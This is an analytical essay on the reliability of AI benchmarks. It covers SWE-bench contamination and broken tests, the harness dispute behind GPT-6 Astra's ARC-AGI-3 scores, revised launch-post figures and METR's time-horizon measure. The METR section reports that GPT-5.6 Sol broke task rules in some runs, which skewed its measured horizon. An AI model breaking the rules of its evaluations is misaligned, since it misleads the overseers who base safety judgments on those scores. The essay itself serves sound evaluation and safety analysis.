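If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82. Either it remembered what the tests required, or it worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, in which case the tasks were not as close to impossible as OpenAI's reviewers said.

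Anthropic argued that contamination did not explain the improvement. *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the company had a version of Claude estimate how likely each solution was to be memorised, removed every task flagged for any model, and compared the scores again. The method mainly detects copied code and comments, and could miss a model that remembers only the name of a parameter, as GPT-5.2 did. Large-scale copying is therefore unlikely, but memory may still have helped in subtler ways.

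The highest score that SWE-bench Verified allows matters to anyone who reads a model's score as a sign of danger. In *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter converted the scores into the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The 80.8% of Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out at 6 hours, and the new model's 93.9% at 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without knowing that maximum, the result "could really be anything".

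### The replacement fails too

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Within eight months the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and experienced engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. The engineers' review, with five engineers per task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

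This time the audit covered errors that raise scores as well as errors that lower them. For 9.4% of all the tasks in the benchmark, the fault the engineers named most often was lax tests, which can let an incomplete solution pass. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests or unclear or misleading instructions, which lower the score. Subtracting those tasks leaves about 75% as the highest score a model could reach without help from leaks or lucky guesses. The best model had already scored higher, and the leak that Sun and colleagues found in the projects' edit histories may be part of the reason.

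OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases". SWE-Bench Pro's strict tests could hide a dangerous ability in a model that solves every task honestly, while its lax tests and the leak could cause a false alarm about a model that doesn't.

### Who gains when a developer retires a test

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, used it to market its models and assess their risks, and then announced that the test was no longer useful. A company in that position can promote a test while its models do well on it and criticize the test once they no longer do.

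The timing is somewhat suspicious. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in half a year, and a figure that barely moves is a poor advertisement for a new model. In June, a month before the retraction, Anthropic reported 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro for its Claude Fable 5 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a trade site, notes that Anthropic used its own harness and that other sources do not confirm the GPT-5.5 figure. Even so, OpenAI was withdrawing support from a test on which a competitor claimed a lead of more than 20 points. OpenAI had also warned in its first post on SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, that models had probably seen the tasks in training, yet it kept using the scores in launches and risk ratings for another year and a half.

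The case for OpenAI is stronger. It published its methods and worked examples, and the audit by Wang and colleagues supports its main finding about faulty tests. The first contaminated model it named was its own. It also publicly withdrew advice that was only five months old, which is embarrassing for any company. Results from later models weaken the suspicion about SWE-Bench Pro. In the run by Sun and colleagues before they closed the leak, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the best published result.

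The flaws are real whatever OpenAI's motives were, but we can't tell from its conduct whether it would have looked as hard for them in a test its own models were leading. A developer could remove that doubt by announcing in advance when it will audit a benchmark and what result would make it drop the benchmark.

### What launches report now

No single coding score has replaced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra opens with three scores, none of them from a software-repair test. SWE-Bench Pro remains in use despite the retraction, and Agarwal and Jain compared leading models on it in August. Vals AI was still running SWE-bench Verified in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 95%.

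OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately for its future tests. It cites GDPval, a set of professional tasks that trained reviewers grade by hand. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot inspect them for faults. Wang and colleagues could check OpenAI's findings only because SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public.

Risk assessments have also moved away from fixed scores. When Anthropic (2026) released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This comparison works even if nobody knows a benchmark's true ceiling, as long as Anthropic judged Mythos 5 correctly and the flaws in the tests affect both models alike.

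## GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists three scores at the top, including 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that created the games, published a score of 62.7% for the same model. Both scores are correct, but the harness gave Astra access to its reasoning from earlier moves in only one of the two runs.

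### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, so general knowledge helps little. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules the player had to discover in earlier ones. ARC Prize has published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

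The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If a person needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model gets 25% for that level. At 50 actions it would get 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

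The final score is an average over all the games, so very different performances can produce the same score. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about 63%. So would a model that played 63% of the games perfectly and scored zero on the rest. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that leading models are closer to the second pattern. Once a model understands a game's rules, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. Astra therefore probably scored 62.7% because it failed to work out a good share of the games, not because it played them all inefficiently.

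ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which readers could easily misunderstand. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them finished it. The human standard for each level is roughly the median among only the players who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

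ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It built ARC-AGI-3 to measure the gap between AI and that standard. A low score is good evidence of a gap, because untrained people can learn most of the benchmark's games in minutes. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks, so a high score is much weaker evidence that the gap has closed. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so there was little need to interpret high scores.

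### How two settings tripled a score

By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's low score to the harness.

The official harness sent the model the current grid as text, with a short prompt saying that it was playing a game and should win. The model reasoned in private and then wrote a reply that ended in an action. The harness carried out the action and discarded the private reasoning, but it kept the reply, so on the next move the model could still read its past moves and any notes in its replies. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began to drop the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 grids at most, which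 a long game would soon exceed.

OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the record, and compaction summarizes the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move.

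The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison cannot show which model plays better, because OpenAI had tested Sol on the public games with its own settings, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on the semi-private games with the official harness.

ARC Prize had chosen a bare harness on purpose. In its early tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, yet left it at 0% on another. A score from such a harness mostly reflects how well its designers understood particular games. Giving every model the same prompt and interface also lets readers compare models from different companies.

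OpenAI's settings contain no knowledge of the games, however. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

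I think OpenAI is right about what the bare harness measures. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move faces a harder task than the human testers did. A shared interface also isn't necessarily neutral, because it puts a model that does most of its thinking in private at a greater disadvantage than one that writes its thinking into its replies.

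But ARC Prize is right to want a common harness for comparisons. The bare harness also usefully tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down.

### Astra with and without its memory

In September ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. It calls the bare version the Standard harness and the version with retained reasoning and compaction the Provider Adapter. These are its results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run:

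| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

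With the adapter, the effort setting hardly changes Astra's score. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. The 99.9% is the best of six nearly identical results. One game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between 98.6% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran each setting only once.

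In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. A likely explanation is that with reasoning off, the model has to do all its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of that thinking in private, which the harness discards. This would fit OpenAI's account from July, but a single run per setting can't confirm it.

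ARC Prize's testing policy limits a single run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but the foundation did not apply that limit to these twelve runs, all of which cost more. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### The comparison that spread

A table near the end of OpenAI's launch post lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter and the other two scores from the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Astra ran with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but does not mention that the other models ran without those changes. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that the same changes nearly tripled Sol's score.

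The mismatched pair, 99.9% against 7.8%, spread widely, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* documents. TNW, a technology news site, admits that its own launch coverage printed both figures without mentioning the harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold increase. ARC Prize did not publish an adapter score for Sol alongside Astra's. If the adapter helped Sol as much on the semi-private games as it did on the public ones, Sol would score about 22% with it.

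The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* made a different mismatched comparison. It compared Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games with 48% for the average human tester, which is OpenAI's estimate for the public games.

Some writers reported both scores on the first day. Buntz (2026) put both results, the lower one first, in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Willison gave the 99.9% first but added the 62.7% in the same sentence. ARC Prize had published both scores prominently, so reporters who checked its page could find them within minutes, but those who relied on OpenAI's post had to notice a footnote.

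### The claim about general intelligence

In its written announcement, OpenAI claims only that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, went further and predicted that people looking back will date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Brockman also hedged by saying that everyone defines AGI differently and that the idea is vague, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which relays a Financial Times story. He now described AGI as closer to a mission than a milestone, although OpenAI had written clauses about it into investment agreements worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and Amazon. Short summaries left out most of this caution. In *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, Ruberry (2026) reported in Semafor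 that OpenAI said the model "meaningfully approximates" AGI.

ARC Prize praised Astra but declined to call it AGI. OpenAI's post quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, saying Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark" because it beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels. The 96% figure also comes from the Provider Adapter. On its own site, ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

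ARC Prize's caution seems right to me, because a company can train a model on many similar games and the scores from either harness wouldn't show it. The designers believe something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. They noticed that Google's Gemini 3 reasoned using the puzzles' correct colour code, though nobody had given it the code or the benchmark's name.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI released Astra later still, so the possibility applies to it too, though it is unconfirmed.

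OpenAI's own tables also include the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. Astra scored 61.2 on it, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. If OpenAI had opened its post with that index, Astra would have looked like a modest update that trailed a competitor.

### Scores that changed after publication

Some of the other scores in the launch post changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrawn it and put it back later that afternoon. The company first blamed a software bug and then an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. These are the largest changes Forlini found:

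| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | After republication, about 5:20 p.m. | At the time of Fortune's report, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, exploits for recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

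OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. It was reviewing the 11.5% score because it came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that Astra's system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious because models, settings and grading methods, he said, often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

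The changes went in both directions, so their direction doesn't show whether OpenAI meant to deceive readers. Astra benefited from the lower hallucination rate, the lower FrontierMath scores for competing models, and a 0.2-point rise in its own coding score. But doubling Sol's score on recent software flaws reduced Astra's lead, and OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health test by almost two points each. By the next day, OpenAI had fully or partly reversed most of the larger changes that favoured Astra, which a company trying to deceive readers probably would not have done.

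Noise could account for even the largest change. The FrontierMath scores are consistent with a test of about 40 problems, so Fable 5.1's fall of nearly ten points would amount to four problems. With that few problems, the standard error is between five and six points, so OpenAI's "few percentage points" understates how much such scores can vary. The same calculation for the hallucination rate requires knowing the number of questions.

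OpenAI also changed its ARC-AGI-3 score before the launch, from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists under embargo to 99.9% in the published version. ARC Prize's table contains both scores, the first at max effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI probably replaced one genuine result with a better one, in line with its stated policy of reporting the maximum score at any effort. Even so, the change is a small example of the practice that Reuel and Hardy describe.

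### Judging risk from the two scores

As with o3-mini's autonomy rating, the stronger harness, here the Provider Adapter, is the better guide to what Astra could do if misused. TNW points out that the adapter uses documented features that any OpenAI customer can switch on, although Live Science describes it as inaccessible to rival developers. OpenAI recommends these features to developers, and they made the runs cheaper.

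OpenAI could not remove the risk just by withholding these features, because a capable model can build its own memory. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which gives the model a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for solutions and keep lasting notes. In a game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols. An autonomous agent with access to an ordinary computer could write similar programs.

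Outsiders have built strong harnesses too. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without Nvidia's harness and cleared every level with it. Strands Agents, which offers software for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 also solved every level with its harness, whose code anyone can download. These results are less impressive if they come from the public games, which developers can study in advance. ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. Still, a safety team would be unwise to assume that only the model's developer can supply a good harness.

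Neither score measures danger directly. An agent that learns unfamiliar rules quickly may also find its way around an unfamiliar computer network, but real networks change, and defenders respond. OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity on other evidence. ARC Prize rejects the conclusion that a score of 99.9% proves general intelligence, and therefore general danger.

The Standard harness is still useful for judging how fast models are improving, because Astra's 62.7% leaves plenty of room for higher scores, while the benchmark is saturated with the adapter. Measuring progress also requires comparing scores from the same harness. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 92 points higher than Sol, but 37 of those points came from changing the harness.

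## METR's time horizon: capability expressed in hours of human work

ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people by counting moves in a game. METR, the nonprofit that asked software maintainers to review benchmark-approved code, uses human working time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. METR runs the tests and publishes the results itself, so developers have less control over this figure than over the scores in their own launch posts.

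### From passes and failures to hours

METR's first suite contained about 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest were single steps that take a software developer one to 30 seconds. The hardest included AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and passes or fails each attempt.

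Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The formula that METR gives in a March 2026 note on its modelling simplifies to:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. METR fits *h* and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make that model's passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

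Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. We can calculate the slope, β, from these two figures. The formula sets the odds of success equal to (*h*/*t*)ᵝ, and a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With both lengths in minutes, 4 = (289/27)ᵝ, so β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58.

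With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. Opus 4.5 has even odds at 4 hours 49 minutes, so at twice that length the odds are 2 to 3, a success rate of 40%. At half the length the rate is 60%. The decline is gradual, which is why the horizon changes so much with the success rate:

| Success rate | Task length on Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours |
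| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |

The model and its test results are the same in every row. The choice of row also affected whether Opus 4.5 looked like an advance. At a 50% success rate, its time horizon was the longest METR had recorded, but at 80% it was about the same as that of older models.

The rows away from 50% are less trustworthy because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, explained this in a list of corrections that METR published in January 2026. Kwa says METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to estimate a 99% horizon at all.

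Even the 50% figure is rough. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates this interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each one. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Why hours were easy to communicate

A time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage score because almost everyone has some idea of what five hours' work involves. A reader who sees 80.1% on GPQA Diamond has to find out what the questions are and how well people answer them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that human time is the most useful way to make benchmark performance intuitive.

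Measuring capability in hours also lets METR compare models that no single benchmark could. Second Thoughts points out that benchmarks saturate too quickly for their scores to form a long trend. METR can put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as a model that writes complex programs. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line that readers can easily extend to a week, a month or a year.

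But a percentage has one advantage over hours, which is that it shows how much room a test has left. Readers can see that a score of 96% is near the maximum, but they can't tell from a 12-hour horizon that METR's suite in early 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours.

The measure soon reached people who don't read benchmark tables. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study the chart and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons. It describes METR as a 30-person organisation that accepts free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies.

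Forecasters of extreme outcomes also relied on METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes this, along with a Google DeepMind engineer's remark that the benchmark introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. Forecasts built on the trend depend heavily on how it continues. According to Kwa, changing one parameter in the AI Futures model, which controls how far growth speeds up, can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

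Governments received the figure in a more careful form. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It said that the time horizon of the best systems had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. The same sentence specified the 50% success rate and limited the claim to software engineering and related research tasks, qualifications that press headlines usually have no room for.

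### What the hours do not mean

By February 2026 the confusion was common enough for MIT Technology Review to publish *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. According to Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways. Kwa's corrections address most of these misreadings.

The hours in METR's time horizon measure how long tasks take a human, and a model that succeeds usually finishes much faster. The most common mistake is to treat the horizon as the time a model can work alone, a mistake the name encourages. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, for example, describes METR as testing how long AI systems can handle difficult real-world tasks by themselves.

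A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, yet other readers assume that they can hand over any shorter task. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, which will make each intervention take longer.

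A horizon measured on software is also a poor guide to other work. When METR applied the method to operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. For a model with Opus 4.5's result on software, that would mean three to seven minutes. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts extended the original finding from software to tasks in general, a claim METR's paper did not make.

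Second Thoughts objected to another inference, from the trend line to the prediction that AI would replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study offered little evidence on that question and, if anything, was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

Kwa also says the comparison depends on which humans METR picks. Its testers are skilled professionals, but the best engineers at AI companies would finish the same tasks faster, which would lower every horizon. Different conventions for timing people could change the results by more than a quarter. These conventions matter less for the trend, because the same choice moves every model's horizon in the same direction.

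### A suite running out of hard tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the measure, enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals.

The larger suite became inadequate within weeks. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the suite contains tasks that are clearly too hard for the model, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quoted David Rein of METR urging readers to take the noise in the measurement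 seriously, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of recent months was real.

In March METR corrected its formula by removing a penalty term that had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other choices affected the estimates, using Opus 4.6 as its main example because that model's horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

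In one of these tests, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the curve, which pushes its 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

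The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

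The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

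Most of these alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models and raise their 80% horizons, so the standard method probably somewhat overstates the usual headline figure. But the estimates from reasonable alternatives generally stay within the published intervals, so the correction matters mainly for readers who remember only "12 hours".

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with three different horizons. The model had broken the rules in some runs, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, and the result depended on how METR scored those runs:

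| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months or so, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR excluded the rule-breaking runs and then had no data on several of the longest tasks.

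When a model breaks the rules, counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting the run as a success credits it with work it did not do. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it scored Astra's refusals in its biology test.

METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. Both are reasonable evidence, but the trend cannot reveal a sudden jump, because using it assumes that the new model has not made one, and OpenAI supplied the scores for its own model.

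OpenAI also reviewed METR's text before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its saturated task suite on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) credits The Information with the two main results: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

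Faisal says the earlier chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, which makes the new rate look almost unchanged. Kwa says the long-run trend in the original paper was one doubling every six to seven months. The recent pace is nearly twice as fast as that trend.

For the update, METR also gave models tasks that require judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

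Models are improving at this kind of work as well. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without a clear right answer to remain hard to establish. One obstacle is grading, because a person has to read every answer and experts may disagree about its quality.

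The way developers train models may explain the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on tasks where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Such tasks are also easy to include in a benchmark. Kwa concedes that METR could avoid overestimating real-world performance only by building automatically graded tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which is hard.

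The update's two main findings can support very different impressions of danger. People who worry that AI will soon take over AI research can cite the 3.6-month doubling time, while sceptics can cite the useless test designs. That worry was already in the news because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had appeared two weeks earlier.

### Messy work and reliable work

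Critics had said from the start that METR's tasks were too tidy. In the original paper, METR rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because METR itself considered the messier tasks more like real work. Witkin also argues that the benchmark would then have attracted far less attention.

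He is probably right about the attention. The 30% limit is out of date for current models, but the objection still holds. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

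AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji told MIT Technology Review that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports her with internal data. Agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Task length predicts success on average, but the kind of work may matter more for any particular job.

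Reliability is a separate problem. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that the value of a model with a 50% success rate depends on who uses it. It can be transformative for a researcher who checks every result and throws away the failures, but it is a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers and needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. On Opus 4.5's curve, a 95% success rate corresponds to tasks of about two minutes.

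For misuse, the appropriate success rate may be lower than 50%, because attackers can usually retry and a model that succeeds one time in five may be good enough. Customers, researchers and safety teams need different success rates, so publishing time horizons at two rates, as METR does, is better than publishing them at only one. Publishing the fitted curve would be more useful still, provided that readers also saw how little data supports its ends.

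### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that AI agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding benchmark estimates were about six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer. Naam says the gap is growing.

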